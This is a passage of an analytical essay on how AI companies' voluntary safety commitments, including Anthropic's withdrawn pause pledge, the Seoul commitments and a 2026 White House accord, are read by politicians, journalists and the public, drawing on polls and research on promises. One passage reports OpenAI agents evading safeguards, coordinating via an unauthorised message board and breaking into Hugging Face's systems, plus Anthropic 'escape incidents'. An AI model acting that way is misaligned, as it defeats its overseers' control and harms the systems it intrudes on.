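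OpenAI came closest to meeting its trigger. It defines "critical" cybersecurity capability as the ability, without human help, to find and exploit severe, unknown flaws in real software or to carry out complex attacks on highly secure targets. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* (2026), the company paused some internal development of Astra and activated its safety protocols. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders told three AI CEOs to stop building* (2026) describes this as the first time a major lab had voluntarily slowed a model over cyber risk.

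Sanders didn't mention Astra, although it was the best evidence he had that a company had reached one of its thresholds. It was also awkward for him, because OpenAI seemed to be doing at least part of what it had promised. Whether pausing "some" development was enough depended on which safeguards OpenAI already had, and outsiders could not check that.

Sanders declared that all three triggers had been reached. "That moment is here," he wrote. "AI capabilities HAVE reached a critical threshold." He cited the head of the CIA, who had called AI models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". Sanders used "critical" in its everyday sense, but the OpenAI and Meta frameworks define the term, and each company decides whether its own model fits the definition. Someone who doesn't trust the companies to judge their own models may find Sanders's usage reasonable, and TechRepublic thought the hard question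 was who decides when a pause begins. Still, his argument doesn't show that any of the three companies had broken its promise as written.

Sanders correctly dated the Anthropic quotation to 2023, but he did not tell his readers that Anthropic had removed its pause commitment less than six months before his letter. He also stopped the quotation before the words that refer to the safety procedures for the particular level a model has reached. Without those words, Anthropic seems to have promised to pause whenever its safety work in general fell behind.

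Reporters covering the letter also missed the removal. The Next Web and TechRepublic do not mention it. Neither does the Axios article that the Lebanese site Ya Libnan republished as *Sen. Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026), nor 鲍's summary of the letter for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *美参议员桑德斯致信OpenAI、Anthropic和Meta*. The Next Web wrote in the present tense, as if all three companies' promises were still in force, although by August Anthropic had only the narrower delay clauses that depend on its competitors.

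It is not clear why Sanders left out the February removal. His staff may simply have worked from the old text, since Anthropic's withdrawal of the promise would have been much better evidence of betrayal than a hacking incident. But he also had a reason to omit it, because he was asking the executives to "stand by your words", which is an odd request to make of a company that has publicly taken them back.

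He also cited the companies' own scientists, who had called for what he described as a pause button. More than 1,200 employees of leading labs had signed a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to pace development. The Next Web notes that their reasoning weakens the case for his demand, because they argued that no lab could risk slowing down alone. Anthropic had given much the same reason for dropping its commitment to pause.

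Sanders ended by threatening that he and his Senate colleagues would act if the companies did not. Axios wrote, in an article republished by Ya Libnan, that legislation led by a progressive like Sanders was unlikely to pass in that Congress. It predicted symbolic bills and public pressure, followed by investigations and subpoenas if Democrats won either chamber in November. 鲍 reported that House Democrats wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson on the same day to ask for hearings with AI chief executives.

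None of the three companies had replied publicly when The Next Web published its article that day. 鲍 quotes Anthropic as saying, about the escape incidents, that it could overcome such risks with closer monitoring of its test systems and more alignment research. Its statement did not address the charge of betrayal.

### The British letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro

A year earlier, about 60 British parliamentarians had signed a letter making an accusation that was easier to check. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), released on 29 August, accused Google DeepMind of failing to honour the Frontier AI Safety Commitments it had signed in Seoul. The complaint was about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released that March.

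The signatories relied on Google's promises about testing and disclosure, and did not claim that it had crossed a threshold or ignored a duty to stop. Google had agreed to test models before deploying them, with input from independent evaluators "as appropriate", and to be publicly transparent about the process. It had also agreed to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders took part. Anyone could see that there was no Gemini safety report on release day, whereas people outside Meta cannot easily tell whether one of its models poses critical risk.

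TIME, which saw the letter before publication, and Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, an earlier article for Fortune, together give this sequence:

- 25 March 2025: Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report.
- 2 April: a spokesperson tells Fortune that Google tested the model before release and that a report is "forthcoming".
- 3 April: Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, tells TechCrunch that there is no report because the release is "experimental". Days earlier, Google had opened the model to all its free users.
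- 16 April: Google publishes a model card, a short document about the model, with a brief section on safety tests.
- 28 April: Google adds a 17-page document on specific tests. It mentions "third-party external testers" but does not name them.
- 29 August: Google tells TIME that the testers included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and that the institute received the model only after its release.

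A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments", including the Seoul ones. The spokesperson said the company's models, Gemini 2.5 among them, go through rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI". The statement was true, but a reader would probably assume that UK AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 before its public release.

The strength of the parliamentarians' case depends on the charge. The missing report looks bad, and most people would expect a safety report to come out with the product. But the Seoul passages that Nolan and Kahn quote set no deadline. They also let a company withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", an exception the parliamentarians didn't mention.

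They had a stronger case about outside testing. Google had promised to explain what part governments played, but it didn't answer when journalists asked in April. It took a public letter to get a reply, which came five months after the release and made Google look worse. The words "as appropriate" gave the company some discretion over whom to involve before release, but they don't justify its silence afterwards.

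The signatories also left out details in Google's favour. They wrote that "only a minimal 'model card' appeared" a month after the release, but the card came after 22 days and a much fuller document followed 12 days later. Google concluded there that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous. By Google's own assessment, the Seoul promise not to deploy a model whose risks it could not contain did not apply.

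Several news reports described the letter as an accusation by lawmakers, which is accurate but incomplete, because a campaign group, PauseAI UK, organised it. The letter gives the group's London address as the sender's, and the group's volunteers emailed their MPs asking them to sign. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest*, a page about a demonstration outside the company's London office, makes the same charge more bluntly: "Google DeepMind have broken their promises". PauseAI almost certainly drafted the letter, although neither TIME nor Fortune names a writer. The politicians who signed were willing to endorse the accusation, but they may have done so without comparing the model card with the Seoul text.

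The word "parliamentarians" also covers a wide range of people. Of the 63 people PauseAI UK now lists, only 14 are members of the House of Commons, which has 650 seats. Another 22, including two bishops, sit in the House of Lords, and 27 sit in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Joseph Miller, the group's director, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London, but that it was also concerned about apparent violations by other companies. TIME noted that xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, released that July.

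TIME and Nolan's Fortune article, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (2025), both wrongly dated the Seoul summit to February 2024. The summit took place on 21 and 22 May, according to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024*, and the government published the commitments on the first day, according to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nolan's April article with Kahn gave the correct month.

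### Governments as sponsors

Governments had asked for many of these promises. In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. That September it announced, in a fact sheet preserved by Longterm Wiki, that it had "secured" a second round from eight more. The word "secured" suggests that the White House had the matter under control, but the same sentence called the commitments "voluntary", so readers were unlikely to mistake the announcement for a new law.

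The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* is cautiously worded. In it, the companies make eight promises, about matters such as testing, security and public reporting, and "intend" them to last until regulation covers the same ground. Promises that mention particular models apply only to those more powerful than the company's current best. The companies agreed to publish the results of tests for dangerous capabilities only as far as they could do so responsibly. None of the promises specifies a capability that would require a company to stop, so a company could have kept them all and still released a very dangerous model.

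The companies also promised to publish a report for every significant new release, again without a deadline. Nolan and Kahn thought Google had gone back on this promise as well when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told them that if companies could not keep even their most basic voluntary commitments, lawmakers would have to write and enforce requirements that the companies couldn't shirk.

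The British government used stronger language in 2024. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that the Seoul commitments "ensure" that the leading companies "will provide transparency and accountability", according to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2024*. A voluntary promise can't ensure this, and the government already had reason to doubt it. Four developers had agreed at an earlier summit to let the government's AI safety institute test their models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to do so. When a reporter raised this problem with the responsible department and asked when it would push for mandatory rules, the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

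President Trump went further still. On 29 September 2026 he and senior executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out, the document describes four layers of control:

1. internal controls on what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended
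2. a company team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

None of the four includes a capability threshold or a commitment to delay, so the Accord is not an if-then commitment. A company could carefully audit a dangerous model, release it, and still comply.

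Trump told reporters that the Accord would be "morally binding", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, for the Associated Press. He also called it "almost like a constitution, in a way" and "a form of protection", according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. These descriptions are not very consistent. "Morally binding" implies that no court will enforce the Accord, while a constitution is a country's highest law. By calling it "protection", Trump comes close to the guarantee reading, because he is telling the public that the agreement will keep them safe.

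Some of what the signatories wrote supported him. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes them at length. They wrote that the controls would give the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended", that they were committed to the measures whether or not the law required them, and that "it may make sense" to turn them into law over time. Webindia123 reported that the document "mandates" the four layers but also called the Accord voluntary. Mascellino wrote that companies "should" adopt the layers and that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements.

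Two people close to the Accord described it very differently. In the Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the Accord but called it only "a start", and told reporters that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion". Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before.

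A government that doesn't want to regulate has a reason to make a voluntary promise sound strong. Earlier on the day of the signing, Trump had said that his government would not limit AI development or support "guardrails". When a journalist asked the British department about mandatory pledges, it similarly pointed to voluntary ones. The 2023 commitments were slightly different because the companies agreed to them as a stopgap until regulation arrived.

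### Belief and political use

Politicians can quote a company's promise to accuse it of hypocrisy, whether or not they believe the promise is binding. This is useful because voters understand such an accusation more easily than an argument about capability tests.

Letters and speeches show directly how politicians use commitments, but they are much weaker evidence of what politicians believe, because their purpose is to persuade. Staff drafts, private interviews, or a decision that someone took because they trusted a pledge would be better evidence. Britain's delay in regulating AI does not clearly show such trust. Peter Kyle said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests, and he later became the minister responsible. By February 2025 the government had delayed its plans to regulate AI, but the reason TIME reported was a wish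 to stay closer to the Trump administration's hands-off approach, not confidence in the companies' promises.

The public statements suggest that these policymakers knew the promises had no legal force. Baroness Kidron, who signed the British letter, said in an accompanying statement that "voluntary safety promises only work if they're transparent". Trump used the word "morally", and Sanders would have had little reason to threaten Senate action if he had thought the companies already had a legal duty to pause.

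They may still have held the binding-pledge reading in a moral sense, in which a company owes the public what it has promised. The Bishop of Oxford, another signatory of the British letter, said that Google's failure "betrays the trust necessary for responsible innovation", and Sanders also wrote of betrayal. This language fits that reading well. But neither man said whether a company may change its commitment after giving notice and reasons, which is where the binding-pledge and revisable-policy readings differ. Sanders had an opportunity to address this, since Anthropic had changed its commitment in that way.

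Sanders had told companies to keep the promises they had made. In 2026, five state legislators instead asked them to negotiate a new one, a request that reveals more about what the legislators thought of the existing promises. Three of them, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, had written their states' AI safety laws, so they had some expertise. The other two were state senators from New York and Illinois. Under the legislators' proposed Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, the companies would agree among themselves to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up, and independent third parties would verify compliance.

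The proposal addresses two weaknesses of the commitments that Sanders quoted. A company would no longer be the only judge of its own compliance, and it would have less reason to fear that slowing down would let a rival get ahead. The legislators were responding to reports that OpenAI's agents had evaded safeguards, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI was at the same time unveiling GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to the California Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, a press release that includes no reply from the companies.

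The legislators wanted the agreement because they expected the companies to keep racing while governments worked to catch up. They stressed that it would not replace state, federal or international action.

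## What does the public make of them?

Unlike politicians and journalists, most people leave no written record of how they read the companies' promises, so the evidence about them has to come from surveys. Pollsters have often asked Americans whether they trust AI companies, want AI laws or would like a pause. But none of the results below comes from the most important question, which would quote a conditional safety commitment and ask people what it means.

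On this evidence, nobody can say what share of the public would take such a statement as a guarantee, a pledge, a plan or an advertisement. A pollster could easily find out by showing people the opening sentence of Anthropic's old policy, about not training or deploying certain models without adequate protections. Respondents could be asked whether the company may change the promise, who decides that the protections are adequate, and whether the sentence means that Claude is safe.

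Existing polls show whom people want to set the rules, how far they trust the companies and what motives they suspect, but not what they think a company has promised. Someone who wants a law requiring safety tests may think the companies have promised nothing, or may think they have promised a lot and might back out.

### The closest survey questions

Four organisations have asked closely related questions. The polling company Verasight asked about motives (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). The AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, asked who should set and check safety standards. It published the full wording in *AI Toplines* (2026) and its interpretation in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Just Capital, which promotes responsible business, asked about a pause (*People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast*, 2026). Anthropic asked about trust (*Results from the first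 Anthropic Public Record*, 2026).

| Poll | Sample | Question, paraphrased | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, from 18 June 2026 | What are the regulations proposed by AI companies mainly designed to do? | Benefit the companies 43%, protect the public 9%, both equally 15%, not sure 33% |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely US voters, 10–11 June 2026 | Should government review of advanced models before release be required or voluntary? | Required 65%, voluntary 22%, not sure 14% |
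| AI Policy Institute | Same | Should the government or the companies lead on safety standards? | Government 62%, companies 24%, not sure 14% |
| AI Policy Institute | Same | Should companies hold off building smarter-than-human AI until they can show they control it? | Agree 82%, disagree 8%, not sure 10% |
| Just Capital | 1,000 US adults, 18 August 2026 | Would a pause in AI development increase your trust in AI companies? | A lot 18%, a little 33% |
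| Anthropic | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, 1 November–11 December 2025 | Do you trust AI companies to make decisions about AI's development and use? | Yes 15% |

Verasight asked people about the regulations that AI companies had recommended to governments. Of those who gave a view, 64% thought the proposals mainly served the companies and only 14% thought they mainly served the public. This is indirect evidence for the marketing reading, because the survey didn't ask about the frameworks that companies write for themselves. Verasight blurred the difference in a second write-up, *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), where it described the result as distrust of the companies' attempts to "self-regulate".

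People who chose the most popular answer agreed that the companies benefit by "shaping regulations in ways that favor" established firms. They suspect regulatory capture, in which big companies help write rules that hurt their smaller rivals. Such rules help the big companies only if they bind somebody, whereas people who see the commitments as marketing think they bind hardly anybody. The 43% may therefore include people with quite different complaints.

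The AI Policy Institute came closer to describing a real framework. In its option for company-led standards, "AI companies would develop and follow their own safety standards" and judge their own compliance. That is a fair summary of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, except that the policy also includes limited outside review. 24% of likely voters preferred this option to standards set and checked by the federal government. Respondents were choosing the system they wanted, so someone who chose government standards might still believe that the companies' current promises are sincere, or even that they are working.

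The institute made people choose between two approaches or say they were not sure. They could not choose both, although the state laws in California and New York build on frameworks that the companies write themselves. The order of the questions may also have raised support for the stricter option, because shortly before the question on required review, the institute had asked about government tests for models that could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. The institute describes its work as independent research, but it presents the results as majority support for mandatory standards, as the title suggests.

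The institute tested eight wordings, and support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78%, so it is unlikely that one loaded question produced the majority. The exact gap between required and voluntary review is less certain, because the respondents came from opt-in online panels and the institute reports a margin of error of 4.2 points.

The statement about smarter-than-human AI is the closest thing in these polls to an if-then commitment. It has a condition, that companies "can demonstrate they can control" such systems, and a fallback, which is not to build them. But it doesn't specify a test or who would judge the results, and it covers all companies instead of one. The institute asked people to agree or disagree without giving them an opposing argument, which tends to produce high agreement.

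Support for a conditional halt was much lower when the alternative was mandatory guardrails. The same voters considered a ban on systems more powerful than today's that would last until research had proved them safe. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but only 21% chose it over mandatory guardrails, which 66% preferred. The ban and the statement about smarter-than-human AI cover different systems, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the 82% should not be taken as a settled public demand for companies to stop.

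Just Capital asked about a general pause to allow more careful evaluation of each model release. In its poll, 72% supported pausing or slowing development for this purpose, and 51% said a pause would increase their trust in AI companies, most of them "a little". These respondents were predicting their reactions about three months before Anthropic paused releases, and people are not very good at predicting how an event will change their minds.

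The question was also about pausing rather than promising to pause. Someone might credit a company for holding back a finished model but not for a document saying it would. Just Capital used an online sample with quotas for age, education and gender rather than random selection, so it reports no margin of error. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a probability-based panel, with about 1,300 US adults in each of two waves. A question about company promises would be more informative in a series like that.

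Some of Just Capital's respondents saw the problem that led Anthropic to drop its pause commitment. When asked about the drawbacks of a pause, 40% said the loss of US technological or military dominance would be a major problem, 35% said the same about the difficulty of getting international AI companies to cooperate, and a third about more competition from Chinese models. These respondents might well accept a competitor clause if someone explained it to them, but Just Capital did not ask about one.

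Anthropic's survey has by far the largest sample. YouGov, a polling firm, did the fieldwork and weighted the answers to match the US population. Anthropic's announcement does not give the exact wording of the question on trust. Anthropic has an interest in how the public sees it, but the result is unflattering, so bias in its favour is less of a worry.

Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. Independent experts got 43%, but the federal government and international bodies each got only 20%, so much of this distrust is not specific to AI companies. The fieldwork ended more than two months before Anthropic removed its pause commitment, so the low figure cannot be a reaction to that decision.

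In April, however, Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) reported that 43% of 2,840 registered voters thought the companies should be "primarily responsible" for the safety of AI, while 28% named the government and 26% an independent body. This could mean support for self-regulation, but "responsible" can also mean accountable when something goes wrong. The second meaning fits better with the rest of the poll, in which 57% wanted significant government regulation of AI and another 34% wanted some. It also fits Anthropic's survey, where the most popular way to make AI serve humanity was to hold companies legally liable for harm.

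### An experiment in seven countries

All of these polls are American, and most cover one issue at a time. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, studied how much the choice between public and private rules matters to people when they have other things to weigh. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random, and researchers infer from the choices how much each feature counts.

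The experiment had five steps:

1. In December 2025 the survey company Dynata recruited at least 2,000 adults in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, for a total of 14,239.
2. Each person read a short text about the benefits and risks of AI in one area, which was the workplace, policing or warfare.
3. The person then saw two imaginary proposals for regulating AI in that area. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation. Its authors were either government authorities or technology firms, and it applied either nationally or internationally.
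4. The person chose one of the two and rated both on a scale from 1 to 7.
5. Everyone judged three pairs in each area, nine pairs altogether.

Because of random assignment, the proposals written by firms had the same mix of aims and levels as those written by governments across more than 250,000 judgements. If people chose the firms' proposals less often, the difference must be due to authorship or chance.

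People were only 2.9 percentage points less likely to choose a proposal if technology firms wrote it, but 12.5 points more likely to choose one if it aimed at safety instead of innovation.

The 2.9 points understate the preference a little, because the two proposals in a pair often had the same author. Three features with two versions each make eight possible proposals, and the researchers never paired a proposal with its exact copy. Each proposal could therefore be paired with seven others, three of which had the same author, so authorship could affect the choice in only four pairs out of seven. In those pairs, the government's proposal must have won about 52.5% of the time (0.5 + 0.0286 ÷ (2 × 4/7) = 0.525). The same calculation gives safety a win rate of about 61% over innovation.

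The published estimates also show that people would rather have had the government write the safety rules, but cared more about a proposal's aim than about who wrote it. On average, they chose a national proposal for safety written by technology firms about 53% of the time, and one for innovation written by government about 44% of the time. A frontier safety framework is like the first proposal, since it is meant for safety and written by a technology firm.

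Lundgren and Tallberg found that people in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred rules written by governments. Brazilians slightly preferred rules from technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Preferences also varied by subject. Proposals written by companies scored 4.6 points lower in policing and 3.4 points lower in warfare, but company authorship made no clear difference in the workplace.

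The preference for government may be even weaker than the average suggests. Everyone considered the three areas in a random order, and this preference was three to four points stronger in the second and third areas than in the first. If the overall average is 2.9 points, the preference in the first area must have been close to zero. People may have needed practice before they paid attention to authorship, or repetition may have made them think it was important. The preference for safety was about equally strong throughout.

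These results seem to conflict with the AI Policy Institute's finding that Americans preferred government-led standards by 62% to 24%. The difference probably comes mostly from the questions. The institute asked about authorship alone and stated that the companies would check their own compliance. Lundgren and Tallberg mentioned authorship alongside two other features and said only who would develop the regulation, so a respondent could imagine a government enforcing rules that the firms had written. People can also consistently prefer the government when asked directly and give authorship little weight when safety is also at stake.

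The experiment's three areas did not include catastrophic harm from the most capable models, which is what the companies' frameworks cover. People might care more about who writes the rules when the risk is a biological weapon. The participants also judged proposals for regulation, and nobody told them that a company could withdraw its rules later. An experiment that told them this would test something much closer to the revisable commitments that companies publish.

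### Do voluntary promises reduce demand for law?

Even a promise that people only half believe could affect policy if it makes them less eager for a law. The best evidence on this comes from environmental politics. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) proposed in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* that companies can use modest voluntary restraint to head off stricter government rules.

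Researchers ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that demand environmental regulation. The conservation group Audubon helped them study the activists. They examined how each group responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes, and whether those programmes changed people's desire for government action. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, a later article on the same question, notes that the research covered six environmental issues and that few scholars had previously studied this effect on public preferences.

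Relatively modest programmes dissuaded voters, activists and officials from seeking more drastic government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. Activists and officials presumably knew more about the subject than most voters did, so inattention alone is unlikely to explain the result.

A company that restrains itself for good reasons could weaken public demand for a law as much as one that does so to avoid a law. Weaker demand is not always bad. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* cites research suggesting that self-regulation can save on transaction costs. But the benefits may be smaller than those of government regulation, and they depend on the self-regulation being genuine. A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise after the public has stopped pressing for a law.

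If the same thing happens with AI, joint commitments should have more effect than one company's policy. The Seoul commitments and the White House Accord look more like an industry acting together than Anthropic's policy does, though neither covers every developer. The environmental result also came from people who had just learned about the programmes, and a commitment can't reassure people who have never heard of it.

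Many people probably have no opinion of them. In June, during a public dispute between Anthropic and the US government over the safety of a new model, Verasight asked people whom they trusted more to judge whether the model was safe. Fifty-six percent said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Even fewer people probably know the terms of a frontier safety framework than followed that dispute.

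None of the AI studies above tested the effect directly. To do so, researchers would need to tell a random half of the respondents about a company's commitment and then ask everyone how much they wanted a law. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to choose between public and private rules, which does not show whether an existing private rule makes a public one seem less urgent.

The AI Policy Institute's questions about local data centres offer a partial hint. When the only alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters wanted to ban it. When the alternative was a data centre with mandatory guardrails, support for the ban fell by a third, to 38%. This shows that some voters will settle for less than a ban, but because the guardrails were also a legal requirement, it doesn't show that they would settle for a company's promise.

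Support for AI laws remained very high in June 2026, after almost three years of voluntary commitments. Verasight found 89% in favour of making companies disclose their safety test results, 89% in favour of independent review before release, and 80% in favour of letting the federal government block a risky system. The commitments clearly haven't satisfied the public, but they may have lowered demand for laws, since nobody knows how high it would be without them. Polls also measure approval better than urgency, and a voluntary promise might leave people in favour of a law but less inclined to vote or campaign for one.

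AI also differs from the environmental case in that some of the companies that make voluntary promises ask for regulation too. When Anthropic published its survey, it pointed readers to its proposals for mandatory independent testing and for government power to block dangerous releases. Requests like these could offset any calming effect, since the companies are telling people that voluntary measures are not enough. But when Verasight asked about companies' motives for making this kind of proposal, only 9% of respondents thought they were mainly trying to protect the public.

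### Distrust of a company and distrust of a document

These figures measure trust in the companies rather than beliefs about particular commitments, so they don't show that most people regard the commitments as marketing. Someone who distrusts every AI company might still expect Anthropic to keep a specific public promise, because breaking it would be embarrassing. A person could also like Claude and think well of the people who make it, yet regard the whole policy as public relations.

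The public also doesn't see all AI companies in the same way. In May, the annual Axios Harris poll ranked Anthropic 15th for reputation among the 100 most visible brands in the United States (Axios, 2026), three months after the news coverage of its abandoned pledge. The ranking shows that a company can have a good reputation even though very few people trust its industry to make decisions about AI. It doesn't show that people approved of the change, which many of them may not have noticed.

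When Verasight asked about the disputed model a month later, 14% of respondents trusted Anthropic more than the government to judge whether the model was safe, and 30% trusted the government more. This is consistent with the earlier result, because a person can admire a company and still not want it to judge its own product. That reluctance may matter more than admiration for conditional commitments, since the company usually decides whether its model has reached the threshold.

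Party politics also affects these answers. Verasight found that 38% of Republicans trusted the government more and 9% trusted Anthropic more, at a time when a Republican administration was in a dispute with the company. Axios found that OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from a gap of one point in 2024. Few people can have formed these views by comparing the two companies' policies.

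Some people are probably too distrustful in general to be persuaded by anything a company writes or does. Among those who told Just Capital that a pause would make no difference to their trust, 43% said it would not change their distrust of AI. The half of the sample who expected a pause to increase their trust in the companies seem more open to evidence of how companies behave.

An experiment could separate the two kinds of distrust by showing everyone the same commitment but naming the company for only half of them. If many more people called it marketing when they saw the name, their opinion of the company would account for most of the distrust. Verasight used this method to measure support for a proposal by Bernie Sanders to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund. Support was 69% without his name and 64% with it.

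## Why do readers hear a stronger promise than the text contains?

Reporters wrote of guarantees, a senator wrote of betrayal, and some specialists who had followed Anthropic's policy from the start believed it could force the company to stop. This is surprising, because people who distrust AI companies should see a weaker promise in a safety commitment than the text contains. There are at least four possible reasons: people expect promises to hold, Anthropic put its exceptions in less visible places than its pledge, some of its employees described the policy as firm, and others left out the conditions when they retold it. No researcher appears to have tested any of these explanations on a frontier safety framework, so the evidence for each is indirect.

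### What "commit" and "if" convey

Verbrugge, Dieussaert and colleagues (2005), in *Compelling Promises and Hollow Threats*, quote a dictionary that defines a promise as a statement that the speaker will "definitely" do something. They also draw on the philosopher John Searle, who put promises and threats in one class because both commit the speaker to a course of action. On his account, only a promise creates an obligation.

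Anthropic wrote "commit" rather than "promise" in its pause sentence, but few readers would notice the difference. As Wood, Haigh and Stewart (2016) point out, a mother who offers her son extra pocket money if he washes her car can make a promise without using the word. Whether the listener wants the outcome matters more than the wording. Someone who fears advanced AI would welcome a pause and hear a promise, while a customer waiting for the next Claude model might hear a warning.

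People seem to treat promises as more binding than threats. Verbrugge and colleagues report a 2004 study by Ohm and Thompson, who asked participants whether the speaker was obliged to do what he or she had said. Participants said yes in 90% of responses about promises and 37% of responses about threats.

Verbrugge and colleagues gave 39 secondary school students eight short scenes, four with promises and four with threats. Six "if" sentences followed each scene. They shared the same condition, but their consequences ranged from believable to absurd. The students rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the speaker was to say each sentence and how likely the speaker was to carry it out. The researchers subtracted the second score from the first.

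| | Gap for promises | Gap for threats |
|---|---|---|
| Most believable sentences | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Least believable sentences | 0.52 | 1.40 |
| Average | 0.34 | 0.84 |

The students expected people to make wild threats without following through, but they expected this much less with promises. A pledge to stop training a valuable model is a fairly extravagant promise, so someone who thinks like these students might conclude that the company means it. Still, the students were judging people in everyday scenes, and readers may trust a corporation less.

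The linguists Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky described a different effect in 1971, using the sentence "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars." Strictly, the speaker has said only what happens if the listener mows the lawn, and could pay even if the listener doesn't. But the sentence invites the listener to conclude that there will be no money without mowing, as if the speaker had said "if and only if". Linguists call this conditional perfection. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as common in everyday conversation.

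Beller (2002), in *Conditional Promises and Threats*, found the same pattern among 40 students in Freiburg. In his story, a schoolboy called Henry wants to borrow Bob's bike and promises to help with Bob's homework in return. Other students read a version with a threat, or with the roles reversed. When Beller asked which of three other conditionals followed from the one in the story, 85% chose the one that negated both parts, which for Henry's promise is "no bike, no help". All those who read a promise agreed that it would be broken if Bob lent the bike and got no help. Nearly everyone expected a boy treated that way to be angry.

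Von Fintel (2001), in *Conditional Strengthening*, doubts that listeners routinely hear "if" as "only if". Someone who is told "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars" but doesn't want to mow could sensibly ask whether cleaning out the garage would earn the money too. On his account, listeners can safely conclude only that the money depends on some condition, because a speaker who meant to pay anyway would have had to offer something else to get the lawn mown.

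He accepts the stronger inference where listeners expect a complete list. His example, from the linguist Cornulier, is a rule that people may use a certain seat if they are disabled or older than 70. Passengers assume the rule names everyone who qualifies, since nobody will be there to add to it. A published company policy is more like that rule than like a conversation about the lawn.

Readers can make mistakes when they take "if" to mean "only if". Someone who believes Anthropic applies ASL-3 safeguards only if a model is dangerous will conclude that any model with those safeguards is dangerous. Axios came close to this mistake in May 2025, when it treated the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 as a measure of the model's risk.

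The words "only if" can't explain why people thought the pause was firmer than it was, because they limit the pause to cases where Anthropic's safety work fell behind. If readers made a mistake, it was in thinking the pause had no exceptions, and they didn't need to infer that, since Anthropic had written that it would pause "whenever" the condition held.

Von Fintel's analysis fits better where it treats "if X, then Y" as a claim about every relevant case of X, with the context determining which cases are relevant. Someone who offers to pay for mowing, for example, is not considering the case where the bank fails that afternoon. Anthropic could likewise say that it never had in mind a race against careless rivals. For many readers, though, such a race would have been the most relevant case, because competition is the obvious reason for a company not to pause.

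### Where the exceptions stood

The layout of the policy made the pledge easier to find than its exceptions.

| Version | Pledge | Exception for other developers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Page 2, in bold | Page 10, in the rules for updating the document |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | First sentence of the summary, and again on page 1 | Footnote 17 on page 13, attached to the rule on policy changes |
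| 3.1 (April 2026) | No general commitment to pause | A titled appendix, "Commitments Related to Competitors", which appears in the contents list |

Anthropic's right to amend the policy was much easier to find. In the first paragraph of version 1.0, Anthropic wrote that its framework would "evolve over time", and on page 3 it said that updates would include "course corrections" to existing safety measures. Someone who stopped reading there would have known that the policy could change, but probably not that Anthropic could remove the pause itself.

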